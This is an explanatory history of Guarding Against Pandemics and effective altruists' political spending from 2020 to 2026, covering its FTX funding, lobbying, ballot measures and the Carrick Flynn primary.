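# Guarding Against Pandemics and effective altruism's move into Washington, 2020–2026

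## How the group began, who paid for it and what the law let it do (2020–early 2022)

Guarding Against Pandemics (GAP) was a US advocacy group that pressed Congress and voters to support public spending on preventing the next pandemic. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional staffer, founded it in 2020, a few months into COVID-19. His brother Sam, who had made billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of its money. GAP was the most visible part of an attempt by effective altruists to use private wealth to shape federal policy on catastrophic risks. It lost its main funder when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Donors from the same movement now fund advocacy on artificial intelligence, and GAP's record is one of the few they can learn from.

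### Why these donors cared about pandemics

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money or time. Many of them are also longtermists, who hold that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists reason that a disaster that kills everybody, or leaves the survivors unable to recover, is far worse than one that kills a tenth of humanity, even after accounting for the extra deaths, because every later generation is lost too. Among the few hazards that could plausibly do this, they single out pathogens engineered to spread and kill more effectively than natural ones, and AI systems that their makers can no longer control. Both threats depend on technology that is still developing, so early work might change the outcome, and both had attracted little private money.

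That ranking depends on how much weight a person gives to future generations and on how likely the extreme cases are, and many people reject one or the other assumption. The case for pandemic preparedness can be made without this argument. In the mission statement on its tax return, GAP cited 600,000 American deaths and a $16 trillion cost from COVID-19 and did not mention future generations.

Open Philanthropy was the first of the movement's two large funders to work on biosecurity, which it has done since 2015. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) recommended $16 million over three years for that centre, which Open Philanthropy considered the leading US think tank on pandemic preparedness. A further three-year grant in 2019, before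 COVID-19, came to $20,192,755. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to spend it on policy research and on building up its capacity for communications and advocacy.

Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy was newer and meant to move faster. The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Its interests included the safe development of AI, the reduction of catastrophic biological risk, economic growth and relations between great powers. When a reader asked how these compared, the fund's staff replied that they were more interested in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology. The fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, whose money came primarily from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and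 Nishad Singh. It opened in late February 2022 and shut that November, having made grants worth around $100 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry.

### Who founded GAP, and whose money it was

GAP was founded in July 2020, according to its EA Forum entry, nineteen months before the Future Fund opened. The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID* noted that Gabe Bankman-Fried had worked on Capitol Hill and advised Democratic donors. He ran the group until he stepped down in November 2022. The American Prospect reported that one of his aims was to enable the United States to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. For COVID-19, that would have meant a vaccine by May 2020.

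Sam made his first political donation less than two months before the 2020 election and gave $5.6 million in the eight weeks that followed, according to Jewish Insider's *The young crypto billionaire who wants to change political fundraising* (2021). Of that, $5 million went to Future Forward USA, a committee affiliated with Moskovitz that ran ads for Joe Biden. By July 2021, Jewish Insider described Sam as funding GAP while his brother ran it.

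GAP reported $22,720,248 in contributions on its 2021 tax return, which is reproduced in Intellispect's *Guarding Against Pandemics*. It spent about $11.4 million that year, including $3.5 million on grants to seven other organisations and only $121,064 on staff salaries. It ended the year with $11.7 million in cash. Nearly all of that was the year's surplus, so GAP must have entered 2021 with very little, perhaps $360,000. Contributions reached $23.7 million in 2022, according to filings republished by Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax data. In 2023, after FTX's collapse, they totalled twenty-five dollars.

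It is harder to establish which of Sam's accounts or companies the money came from, because a group like GAP need not name its donors publicly. Intellispect identified a single incoming grant, $2.7 million from a Washington organisation named Planning for Tomorrow. The best evidence on the rest comes from the lawyers who took over FTX in bankruptcy. They alleged in July 2023 that Sam had directed at least $35 million to GAP, most of it from accounts of his trading firm, Alameda Research, that mixed customers' money with the firm's own. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island* (Schwartz, 2023) and The Block's *Bankman-Fried using company funds for criminal defense, FTX says* both reported the claim. The alleged sum would be about three quarters of the $46.4 million that GAP took in over 2021 and 2022.

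This account comes from one side's pleading in a civil suit, but it fits what others had reported. Schwartz cites the *New York Times* for the finding that most of GAP's 2021 income came from Sam. The pleading also shows why both Sam and Alameda can fairly be said to have paid for GAP. Sam owned 90% of Alameda and Wang owned the other 10%, according to FTX's *Complaint* (2023) in a separate suit against the brothers' parents. Sam decided where the money went, and the dispute is about whether it was his to give. When Schwartz wrote, prosecutors had not accused Gabe of any wrongdoing in FTX's collapse.

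The Future Fund did not finance GAP's start, because it did not exist in 2021, when GAP raised its first $22.7 million. The estate traced most of the alleged $35 million to Alameda. The family also gave through a foundation named Building a Stronger Future, which was likewise separate from GAP and pledged $5 million to the news organisation ProPublica (2022).

### Three kinds of organisation, three sets of rules

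On 18 September 2021 the group published *Guarding Against Pandemics* (2021), a fundraising post on the EA Forum that asked for donations of $5,000 or less. The post explained that Sam and others had already funded the group's lobbying well. But the group lacked money that it could legally give to candidates.

GAP was a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which covers "social welfare" organisations. Such a group may accept gifts of any size and lobby to further its purpose without a fixed limit, but it may not give money to a candidate for Congress.

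To give money to candidates, GAP needed a political action committee, or PAC. The law limits both how much a PAC can accept from each donor and how much it can give each candidate. The Federal Election Commission's *Archive of contribution limits* lists a maximum of $5,000 a year for an individual's donations to a PAC in 2021–22. Sam was a billionaire, but the same limit applied to him.

The PAC could give a candidate up to $2,900 per election, or $5,000 if it qualified as a "multicandidate" committee. To qualify, a committee must have more than 50 contributors, have been registered for six months and have contributed to at least five federal candidates. Primary and general elections count separately, so a candidate who ran in both could receive twice the limit.

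A super PAC, by contrast, may take unlimited amounts from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against candidates, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Sam's own super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent money this way in the 2022 primaries.

Suppose that 100 people each gave GAP's PAC the maximum for one year. That makes $500,000, and if the PAC spent all of it on candidates at the legal limit, it would go this far:

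| | New PAC | Multicandidate PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per candidate, per election | $2,900 | $5,000 |
| Candidates it could fund in one election | 172 | 100 |
| Candidates it could fund in both primary and general | 86 | 50 |

GAP told its readers that the number of donors was the bottleneck in political giving, and that small donors therefore had unusual leverage. The arithmetic supports this only up to a point. GAP described its chosen candidates at the time as a small pool. If there were ten of them, a multicandidate PAC could give them $100,000 between them over a primary and a general election, and twenty donors at the cap would supply it in a single year. A reader with the username Larks saw the difficulty and asked what the PAC would do with one more $5,000 donor once it had a hundred. (It could give to party committees and other PACs, or buy its own advertising, but the post had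 asked for money to support candidates.)

Larks also pointed out that donors could skip the PAC and give to candidates themselves. Under the 2021–22 limits, 100 people could together give one candidate $290,000 for a single election, while the PAC could give only $5,000. The PAC was therefore a poor way to get money to a favoured candidate, but it had an advantage in gaining access. A campaign that receives a cheque from a committee with pandemics in its name knows what the donors want, and GAP argued that direct support was the best way to build lasting relationships with lawmakers. Larks thought individual donors could get some of the same effect by writing "for supporting pandemic preparedness" in the notes field of the donation form.

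### The case to effective altruists

GAP built its appeal on the three tests that effective altruists commonly apply to a cause: whether it is important, neglected and tractable. It argued in *Guarding Against Pandemics* that lobbying was important because government is so large. Any plausible private fund for biosecurity is tiny beside a federal budget, and GAP was then asking Congress for $30 billion. Open Philanthropy's two large grants to Johns Hopkins come to about a tenth of one percent of that sum. A lobbying campaign with only a one-in-ten chance of moving the budget could therefore still look cheap.

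GAP claimed its cause was neglected because nobody had systematically used lobbying and donations to draw politicians' attention to catastrophic pandemics. Open Philanthropy had by then paid for years of policy research and some advocacy capacity, so only registered lobbying and campaign donations were missing.

GAP's case was weakest on tractability. It argued that COVID-19 had created public appetite for action and that the opportunity would pass. But it didn't estimate how much a dollar of lobbying or campaign money changes what Congress does, and it conceded that there might be no useful way to measure this. That required a lot of trust from a movement that prides itself on comparing charities by measured results. It wasn't a foolish bet, since the first months after a disaster are probably the best time to ask for prevention money. Still, donors had to judge it largely by their confidence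 in the people running GAP, and much of the discussion under the post was about that confidence.

### What readers objected to

Several readers noticed that a PAC which promised to support officials of both parties was collecting donations through ActBlue, a fundraising platform for Democrats. Guarding Against Pandemics (GAP) answered, in *All of Guarding Against Pandemics's Comments + Replies*, that the PAC was new, that its small pool of "biosecurity champions" was Democratic for the moment, and that it would broaden its fundraising for Republicans as it grew. One commenter replied that it takes effort from the start to avoid sliding into partisanship, and that GAP risked looking like "another Democrat front group". A person who had been working with GAP, but did not speak for it, argued that a narrowly focused lobby had to court Democrats first because they were writing the bill, and that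 aiming for equal numbers from each party would waste money. That reasoning is sound for passing one bill, but less so for a group that calls itself non-partisan and will need allies in the next Congress too. The same person did expect GAP to talk more to Republicans over the following year.

Readers also wanted to know which politicians would get their money. Larks asked for a list, so that people could give directly or leave out candidates they disliked. Another reader could find only two names, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Anna Eshoo, and thought that Warren's proposals mostly compensated people for a pandemic's damage and did little to stop one. The reader suggested that GAP publish the policies it wanted, such as mass testing and faster vaccine development, and back whichever politicians signed up to them. GAP replied to Larks without providing a list and deferred the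 harder questions to an online session with Gabe Bankman-Fried on 12 October, more than three weeks away. One commenter found this far too slow for an organisation already taking money.

The same commenter accused GAP of collecting from people who could not legally give. The post had restricted donations to US citizens, but the donation page had not. GAP had a stronger defense this time. It replied that green card holders could give, and federal law does allow permanent residents to contribute, so the mistake was in the post rather than on the donation page.

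The least satisfying answer was to a reader who asked which funders and experts had vetted the project, and how GAP would avoid damaging political relationships or polarising EA. The person working with GAP could not name anyone. They vouched that several of the right people were "in the loop", but could not promise that those people had enough power to veto a bad idea. They thought a careful group that aligned itself with EA without claiming to represent it carried limited political risk, and that doing no lobbying at all was the worse choice. Nobody in the exchange suggested that the main danger might come from the donor.

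The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that pays some organisers of local EA groups, does not allow them to engage in political activity, so GAP's post *Guarding Against Pandemics* set out what those organisers could and could not do. They could share the donation link or urge members to give only outside working hours and without using EA email accounts. They could give to the PAC themselves, talk about it privately with other members, and hold a discussion of lobbying with GAP as the case study. They could also send the post, which had the donation link in its second paragraph, to their mailing lists as something members might like to read.

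## Lobbying Congress and asking voters for money (2021–2024)

Between 2021 and 2024, GAP funded three campaigns for public spending on pandemic prevention, none of which secured the money. It lobbied Congress for $30 billion, paid for a marijuana tax measure on the Denver ballot, and was the largest donor to a proposed tax on high incomes in California.

### From $30 billion to nothing in Congress

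Before GAP sought the $30 billion, President Biden had proposed it in the American Jobs Plan, his infrastructure proposal of March 2021, for work such as vaccine development and medical stockpiles. Democrats planned to include the money in a bill passed through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve tax and spending bills by simple majority. They expected the whole bill, later named the Build Back Better Act, to cost $3.5 trillion, so pandemic preparedness would have taken less than 1% of it. GAP opened its campaign for the money by announcing at least $128,000 of advertising around Washington, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups.

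By early August Democrats were reportedly considering a cut of $25 billion, which would have left $5 billion. Common Dreams (2021) quoted Gabe Bankman-Fried as saying that having to fight for the money after COVID-19 "defies belief". Buntz (2021) reported that on 3 September the White House published a much larger plan, worth $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including about $24 billion for vaccines. But it asked Congress for only $15 billion to start with, half its earlier request.

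A House committee approved $16 billion on 15 September, and GAP lowered its goal to match. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *25 Stakeholder Groups ask Congress to Support the $16 Billion Funding Level* (2021) announced a joint letter asking the Senate for at least that amount. Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion* lists GAP among the signatories.

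Then Democrats cut the whole bill to $1.75 trillion. The reduced bill included $7 billion for public health infrastructure and $3 billion for pandemic preparedness, according to Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC Applauds House Passage of Build Back Better Act* (2021). The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* gave the combined $10 billion as preparedness money, while Fox News' *Biden's Build Back Better plan calls for 185 times more spending* reported only the $3 billion. The $3 billion is the figure to compare with the original $30 billion.

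The House passed the bill in November 2021. In December, Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced that he would vote against it. The Senate was split 50–50, so the Democrats could not pass the bill without him. A smaller bill under the same number, H.R. 5376, became law in August 2022 as the Inflation Reduction Act, without the pandemic money.

GAP hired well-connected lobbyists from both parties. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists thirteen outside lobbyists, including a former adviser to the Democratic speaker Nancy Pelosi and a former chief of staff of the House Republican Conference. It also lists two former Senate appropriations staff who worked on H.R. 5376.

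GAP's federal lobbying costs were small. Guarding Against Pandemics (2022) disclosed $50,000 for the third quarter of 2021, when the House was writing the bill. GAP disclosed $180,000 for the second quarter of 2022. These totals should include fees to outside firms. The 2021 report reached the Senate almost ten months late and named the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which senators did not introduce until March 2022, so somebody at GAP seems to have reconstructed it afterwards. Monument Advocacy (2022), a firm that GAP hired in October 2022, reported $40,000 in fees and ended the engagement on 14 November, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. At $180,000 a quarter, GAP would have needed more than sixteen years to spend as much on federal lobbying as the $12 million it gave to the California campaign.

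### Why Congress dropped the money

The filibuster lets 41 senators block most bills by refusing to end debate, but it cannot have been the obstacle here, because reconciliation bypasses it. That was a large part of the reason for putting the money in this bill.

Manchin's opposition is a better explanation, though his refusal in December explains only the last step. By then the $30 billion for preparedness had already fallen to $3 billion. He had been objecting to the bill's price for months, so he shares responsibility for the pressure to cut. But that pressure doesn't explain why preparedness lost nine tenths of its funding when the bill as a whole shrank by half. Democratic leaders had to choose what to protect, and they kept $550 billion for climate programmes.

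Public health in general did badly in that contest. The first version of the bill had $51.8 billion for public health infrastructure and preparedness together, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), but the version the House passed had about $10 billion. Older, better-established groups, such as the American Society for Microbiology, had signed the same letter as GAP, so GAP's inexperience is unlikely to be the main explanation.

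One attendee at a 2022 effective altruism conference in Washington recalled Gabe Bankman-Fried saying there that Democratic leaders had asked members for their top three issues, to learn what they could safely cut, and that few or none had named pandemic preparedness. A former Biden official reportedly told the same attendee that the White House could not fight hard for the money because constituents were not asking for it. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the other evidence. *The Fight Against the Next Pandemic Starts Now* (Harris, 2021) reported that twenty of the roughly 270 Democrats in Congress wrote to their leaders in support of the full $30 billion. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee and had supported pandemic spending since at least 2005, was not one of them.

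A poll by GAP and the progressive firm Data for Progress found that 71% of Americans wanted the full $30 billion, according to an opinion piece in OtherWords. GAP had an interest in that result, and people who approve of a programme when a pollster describes it may never raise it with their representative. Harris pointed out that Democrats would have heard from AARP, the retired people's lobby, if they had dropped new Medicare benefits. Pandemic preparedness had no such constituency, and politicians find it hard to claim credit for preventing a crisis.

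Sam Bankman-Fried, GAP's donor, saw the lack of a constituency as an advantage. He told Harris that people had not yet built a political identity around the issue, and he worried that politicising it would leave it stuck in congressional gridlock. He wanted to establish it as a routine budget line first. That can work while a bill has room for small, sensible items, but once leaders had to cut the bill to a fixed total, an item with no public defenders was among the easiest to remove. A popular campaign might not have saved it either. Organisers on the left told Harris that they had struggled to mobilise people after COVID-19, even for universal health care.

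### Denver's marijuana tax

GAP first appealed to voters while the House was still negotiating. On 2 November 2021 Denver voted on Initiated Ordinance 300, which would have added 1.5 percentage points to the sales tax on recreational marijuana and spent the proceeds, about $7 million a year, on pandemic research. Three quarters would have gone to research on protective equipment, disinfection and building design, and a quarter to policy and planning, according to 9News' *Voters reject Denver marijuana tax ordinance*. GAP spent more than $540,000 on the campaign, according to Westword's *Marijuana's 2021 Election Results* (2021). That was less than a tenth of one year's expected revenue, so the campaign could have been worth funding even if it was unlikely to succeed.

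GAP's proposal would have given $7 million a year to CityCenter, a partnership of the University of Colorado Denver, the city and local businesses. Neither the university nor the city had asked for it. The university told Westword that it had not initiated the proposal, was not involved in the campaign and took no position on the measure. Mayor Michael Hancock opposed the measure.

The ordinance lost by about 60% to 40% in the midnight count reported in Axios' *Denver voters reject mayor's 2021 ballot question, approve others* (2021). Voters may have objected more to the tax than to the research. Marijuana buyers in Denver already paid 26.41% in tax, and on the same night Coloradans rejected a statewide marijuana tax, endorsed by the governor, to fund out-of-school learning. Denver voters did approve other funding, including measures for libraries, parks and homeless shelters that passed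 by wide margins.

The marijuana industry also campaigned against the donor. Chuck Smith, who chaired the board of the trade group Colorado Leads, said the measure was "funded by an out-of-town billionaire" and had no connection to his industry. This was a year before FTX failed, when Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation was near its peak.

### California's tax on high incomes

The California campaign was far bigger. Max Henderson, a former Google executive who had helped launch the data site Covid Act Now, led it. Pandemic prevention was "not going to happen at the federal level", he said in KFF Health News' *Tech Titans Want the Richest Californians to Pay for Pandemic Preparedness*, but California could lead. His initiative would have taxed income above $5 million at an extra 0.75% for ten years, so a person with a taxable income of $6 million would have paid $7,500 more a year. The state's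 Legislative Analyst expected it to raise between $500 million and $1.5 billion annually, which the initiative divided as follows:

| Use | Share | Expected sum per year |
|---|---|---|
| A new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention, to fund research on detecting and stopping outbreaks | 50% | $250–750 million |
| Public health programmes | 25% | $125–375 million |
| School buildings, for example air filtration | 25% | $125–375 million |

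GAP gave the campaign $12 million. Sam's firm Alameda had sent GAP the same amount in late 2021 and early 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure*. Alameda's money made up about a quarter of what GAP received in those two years.

The second donor was Open Philanthropy. Published figures for its share range from $6.5 million to $11.1 million, mostly because they describe different dates. KFF Health News reported $6.5 million in April 2022, and Ballotpedia's *Initiative to provide funding for pandemic detection and prevention programs* still had that figure in July. In November 2023 the Los Angeles Times, with access to later filings, put Open Philanthropy's share at $10 million and the campaign's total at more than $21 million. Subtracting GAP's $12 million from that total leaves a little over $9 million, so the $10 million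 is probably rounded up. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists $11.1 million as the amount recommended over two years, updated in July 2022, but the campaign may not have received all of it in cash.

For donors who look for leverage, much of the attraction was that about $22 million could buy a chance at $5 billion to $15 billion over a decade. Opponents objected that the money belonged to somebody else. Govern for California, a political group that opposed the tax, asked in *Destructive Altruism* why the two billionaires did not pay for the institute themselves, and added that Sam did not appear to be a California taxpayer. The question had some merit, because the FTX Future Fund, at its most ambitious, could have funded the institute at the lower estimate for four years from a single year's budget. But it could not have paid for the schools and health departments as well, or promised ten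 years of funding.

The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association opposed the measure too, pointing to a state surplus of nearly $50 billion. The California Teachers Association also opposed it, although a quarter of the revenue was for schools. Health officials supported it. Kat DeBurgh, who directed the association of California's local health officers, preferred funding through a ballot measure to funding through the ordinary budget because voters' decisions are harder to undo.

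By the summer of 2022, inflation was high and Governor Gavin Newsom had not endorsed the tax. The organisers decided to wait. KFF Health News' *California's Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year* reported that they deliberately submitted their signatures on 1 July, one day too late for that November's ballot. Ballotpedia says they submitted the signatures on 5 May and that 1 July was only the deadline for verifying them. In both accounts, the measure moved to the November 2024 ballot.

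Delay looked sensible at the time, and Californians rejected another tax on high incomes that November. Three days after that election, FTX filed for bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy told the Los Angeles Times that it was not supporting the measure for 2023–2024, and a year after the bankruptcy the campaign had $78.56 on hand. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist who studies ballot measures, said an opponent would simply ask why a convicted criminal should get to write California's law.

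### What California gave in return

Since 2014 California has allowed sponsors to withdraw an initiative after it qualifies for the ballot, and some groups use this to bargain with the legislature. On 25 June 2024 Newsom announced such a deal in *California to focus on pandemic preparedness and prevention through precision medicine research* (California Governor's Office, 2024). The organisers would withdraw their tax initiative if the legislature passed SB 164. They withdrew it on 27 June, and the bill became law on 29 June.

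SB 164 moved an existing research programme, the California Initiative to Advance Precision Medicine, into the state's health agency and widened its scope to include pandemic response and prevention, according to CHEAC's *General Government Trailer Bill Summary* (2024). It created no institute or tax, but it authorised the agency to accept money from outside the state government for projects aimed at future outbreaks. This allowed philanthropists to pay for the work, much as Govern for California had wanted, though the two who had backed the ballot initiative were no longer involved.

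Newsom's announcement named no sum. LAist's *Ballot measure madness* reported that he reached an agreement the same day with children's hospitals, which also had an initiative on the ballot, and that they did get money in the state budget. The pandemic campaign had almost nothing left to spend on a fight, so it could probably be satisfied with less.

There is little sign that state money followed later. In 2026 CalHHS's *Celebrating Ten Years of State-funded Precision Medicine Research* put the programme's appropriations over ten years at $67 million, less than a seventh of what the tax would have raised in its lowest-revenue year. The programme's grants had gone to early pilot projects and to research on cancer, childhood trauma and depression. One pilot developed diagnostics for infectious disease and later helped to track COVID-19 variants, but that work began before the deal. For 2026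 the agency planned about $6 million for research on under-represented groups and $2 million for doctoral students and other young researchers.

### How much of this was GAP's doing

GAP's clearest effect was in California, where it supplied more than half of the campaign's cash. Without GAP, the organisers would probably not have collected a million valid signatures or had anything to trade for SB 164. GAP does not clearly deserve credit for the $300 million a year that California added to its public health budget in July 2022. Public health officials had pressed for that money, and Newsom had proposed it in 2021, before the campaign was under way.

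GAP's contribution in Washington is much harder to isolate. The administration had proposed the $30 billion itself, and GAP was one of 25 organisations asking for the $16 billion. GAP also lobbied on the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a larger spending package. The law created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but did not provide the billions requested earlier. Its Senate sponsors had their own reasons for wanting it, and many health groups lobbied on it, so GAP's support is not evidence that GAP was decisive.

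Losing the $30 billion also doesn't prove that lobbying for it was a mistake. The case for lobbying had never depended on a high chance of success, and GAP had no control over Manchin or the size of the bill. The Denver measure is better evidence about GAP's judgement, because GAP could decide whether to back a tax on an unrelated industry and whether to go ahead without the university's support.

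## Spending on candidates and the fall of FTX (2022 onward)

By the start of 2022 Congress had all but dropped the pandemic money, partly because so few members cared about it. GAP and its donor then tried to elect people who did. GAP sent candidates a questionnaire on pandemic policy, and by August 2022 it had endorsed 22 Democrats and 15 Republicans. An endorsement from a little-known lobby wins few votes by itself, but two much richer committees, both funded by FTX executives, were spending in that year's primaries in the name of the same cause.

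### Two committees with FTX money

Protect Our Future, founded in January 2022, supported Democrats. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had been a strategist at GAP. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the PAC considered GAP's endorsements and then spent where it thought money would help most (*Protect Our Future PAC*, 2022). By the end of June it had raised $28 million, including $23 million from Sam Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. The FEC (2023) put its independent spending for the whole election cycle at $24,246,046.

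American Dream Federal Action supported Republicans. Ryan Salame, who co-ran an FTX subsidiary, founded it in March 2022 and gave it just over $15 million. He was its only individual donor, according to the Annenberg center's *American Dream Federal Action* (2022). It spent about $12.6 million on 15 candidates, 13 of whom reached the general election.

Together the two committees spent $36.9 million on campaigning, about fifty times what GAP would have spent on a full year of federal lobbying at its mid-2022 rate. Neither committee belonged to GAP, which decided whom to endorse but not which races the committees funded.

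In The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress*, Levine said the strategy was to support champions of pandemic prevention and so show other politicians that the issue could bring them allies in future campaigns. If that worked, the committee could influence members it had never funded.

Several of Protect Our Future's candidates won their primaries, including Lucy McBath in Georgia, Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Robert Garcia in California. It is hard to know how much the money helped. Shontel Brown of Ohio won with about $1 million in support from the committee, but The New Republic pointed out that she also chaired her county's Democratic party and had a lot of local backing.

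### Oregon's 6th District

Carrick Flynn was one of nine Democrats who ran for the nomination for a new Oregon House seat, which had no incumbent. He was an effective altruist who had worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. He had never held office, and although he had grown up in the area, he had moved back only in 2020.

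Protect Our Future began buying ads for Flynn in February. By the primary on 17 May it had spent $10,452,690 supporting him, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. In the last week it spent another $935,705 attacking Andrea Salinas, a state representative and his strongest opponent. She was the only Democrat it had attacked by late July.

Two other groups helped him. Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC with the stated purpose of supporting Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) reported that its only donor was Protect Our Future. Voters could not have known this before the primary, because the group started spending late enough to delay naming its donor until afterward. It then named the wrong donor, a health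 care advocacy group that knew nothing of any donation. When the newspaper called, Justice Unites Us blamed a typo and corrected the filing.

The third group was House Majority PAC, which is tied to House Democratic leaders and rarely takes sides in contested primaries. It spent nearly $1 million on Flynn, according to Michigan Public (2022). Salon (2022) reported that six of the nine candidates condemned the spending in a joint statement. Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million, a gift that became public only on 20 April. The timing raises the suspicion that he bought its support for Flynn, but does not prove it.

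Press figures for spending to elect Flynn range from $10 million to $14 million, mostly because they count different things. The table adds the items one at a time and divides each running total by Flynn's votes. The last row uses the $1,147,786 his own campaign spent, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*.

| Item | Amount | Running total | Per Flynn vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10.5 million | $10.5 million | $800 |
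| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $0.9 million | $11.4 million | $870 |
| Justice Unites Us | $0.8 million | $12.2 million | $940 |
| House Majority PAC | about $1 million | $13.2 million | $1,010 |
| Flynn's own campaign | $1.1 million | $14.4 million | $1,100 |

Salinas beat Flynn two to one, with 26,101 votes (36.8%) to his 13,052 (18.4%), according to Oregon's official count, the *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*. He lost to her in all five counties but finished well ahead of the other seven candidates.

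A local Democratic organiser put the cost at $1,200 a vote. Even with everything in the table included, it was about $1,100, which still supports her point. She may have been working from an incomplete count, since her figure would have been right if Flynn had received about 12,000 votes.

### What effective altruists made of the defeat

One supporter, who had given Flynn the legal maximum, found the result encouraging. Flynn had come second of nine despite handicaps that a future candidate could avoid: he had few local connections and little practice at talking like a politician, and he had voted in only two of the previous thirty elections. The supporter guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a local community and trained for it. That is a lot to infer from one candidate who won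 about half as many votes as the winner despite record spending on his behalf, and few of these effective altruists could count on $13 million of outside help.

The supporter also concluded that Flynn's ties to crypto had hurt him while his ties to effective altruism had hardly mattered. Opponents and the local press had barely mentioned his veganism or his writing on superintelligent AI. Another effective altruist thought crypto was just the easier target, and that rivals would attack the movement itself once it regularly ran candidates. One primary is not enough evidence to tell which of them was right.

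The organiser, who lived in the district, thought the campaign had misjudged the voters. Flynn's ads sometimes ran three times in an hour of television, yet people asked her what he had done. His website said he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, but not how or with whom. She counted fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. About 450 of Flynn's contributions had come from other states, and she thought those donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by approaching Salinas.

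That suggestion looks stronger in hindsight, because Salinas won the seat in November. GAP had told its donors that supporting candidates was the best way to build lasting relationships with lawmakers, but Protect Our Future had spent nearly $1 million trying to keep Salinas out of Congress. The organiser considered the attack ads plainly false, and at least one effective altruist agreed that the movement's allies should not misrepresent opponents whose help they might later need.

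The broadest criticism came from an effective altruist who thought the movement should not seek office at all. Almost all of its American members lived in places where only a Democrat could win, and only about 3% described themselves as right-wing. He argued that elected effective altruists would therefore become a small faction of the Democratic Party and would have to vote on abortion and taxes as well as pandemics. Republicans would then have less reason to listen to the movement. Because its causes had few organised enemies, he thought its money and researchers would be better used to persuade people already in office. He did not object to individuals running for office or working on campaigns and congressional staffs.

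### What one new member could have done

Flynn's supporters argued that he might get the White House's $65 billion pandemic plan through Congress, and that even a chance below 1% justified the effort. A critic replied that of 101 new representatives in a recent Congress, only 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. He also cited a forecast that gave Republicans an 87% chance of winning the House.

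These numbers allow a rough test. Shortly before the primary, a prediction market gave Flynn about a 50% chance of winning it. Suppose that he was then certain to win the general election, and that he needed a Democratic majority to get anything done:

0.50 × 0.13 × (14 ÷ 101) ≈ 0.009

This comes to slightly under 1%, which is far too high, because it assumes that a $65 billion programme is no harder to pass than the average bill a new member gets passed. If the plan was a hundred times harder to pass, the chance was about one in 10,000.

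Sponsorship is a crude measure of influence, though, because members also amend other people's bills and bargain with their votes. Flynn would have made pandemics his priority when leaders next looked for cuts. But the twenty Democrats who asked for the full $30 billion had not saved it, and one more very junior member would probably not have changed the result. Republicans also won the House, so Flynn would have been in the minority.

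Even with a one in 10,000 chance of success, the spending might have been worthwhile by the standards of the people behind it. At a cost of $14.4 million, the plan would have needed to be worth $144 billion. GAP put the cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion, 1% of which is $160 billion. But with stakes this large, almost any political spending would look justified, including lobbying Salinas. The supporters needed to show that electing Flynn was better than the alternatives, and they could not do that by multiplying a small probability by an enormous benefit.

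### Whether pandemics were a cover for crypto

Reporters and rival candidates suspected that Bankman-Fried was spending to win allies for his industry. Congress was deciding how to regulate cryptocurrency, and he favoured a bill that would have given most of the responsibility to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rather than the Securities and Exchange Commission. Representative Carolyn Bourdeaux, who was running against McBath, said "you just can't help but think" that crypto donors were seeking favour with Congress. Bankman-Fried denied that this was why he backed Flynn. He said the two shared views on altruism, according to The New Republic.

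The Oregon race suggests that Bankman-Fried wanted more than lenient crypto regulation. Flynn had no record on crypto and no obvious interest in it. A donor who wanted only lenient regulation probably would not have put almost half of his political committee's campaign spending behind a novice in a nine-way primary when he could have backed sitting members of the relevant congressional committees for much less. Bankman-Fried was also funding GAP's lobbying and a campaign for a California tax on high incomes, neither of which helped FTX.

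The Republican committee's spending is harder to explain by concern about pandemics alone. It spent $2.4 million on Rodney Davis, who had proposed a bipartisan commission to learn from the response to COVID-19. But it also spent about $3 million on three candidates who had spoken out against COVID restrictions. This is only weak evidence of other motives, since a person can oppose mask mandates and still want better vaccines. The committee also spent over $1.2 million on John Boozman, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees the CFTC. Bankman-Fried personally gave to Boozman and to several Democrats on that Senate committee.

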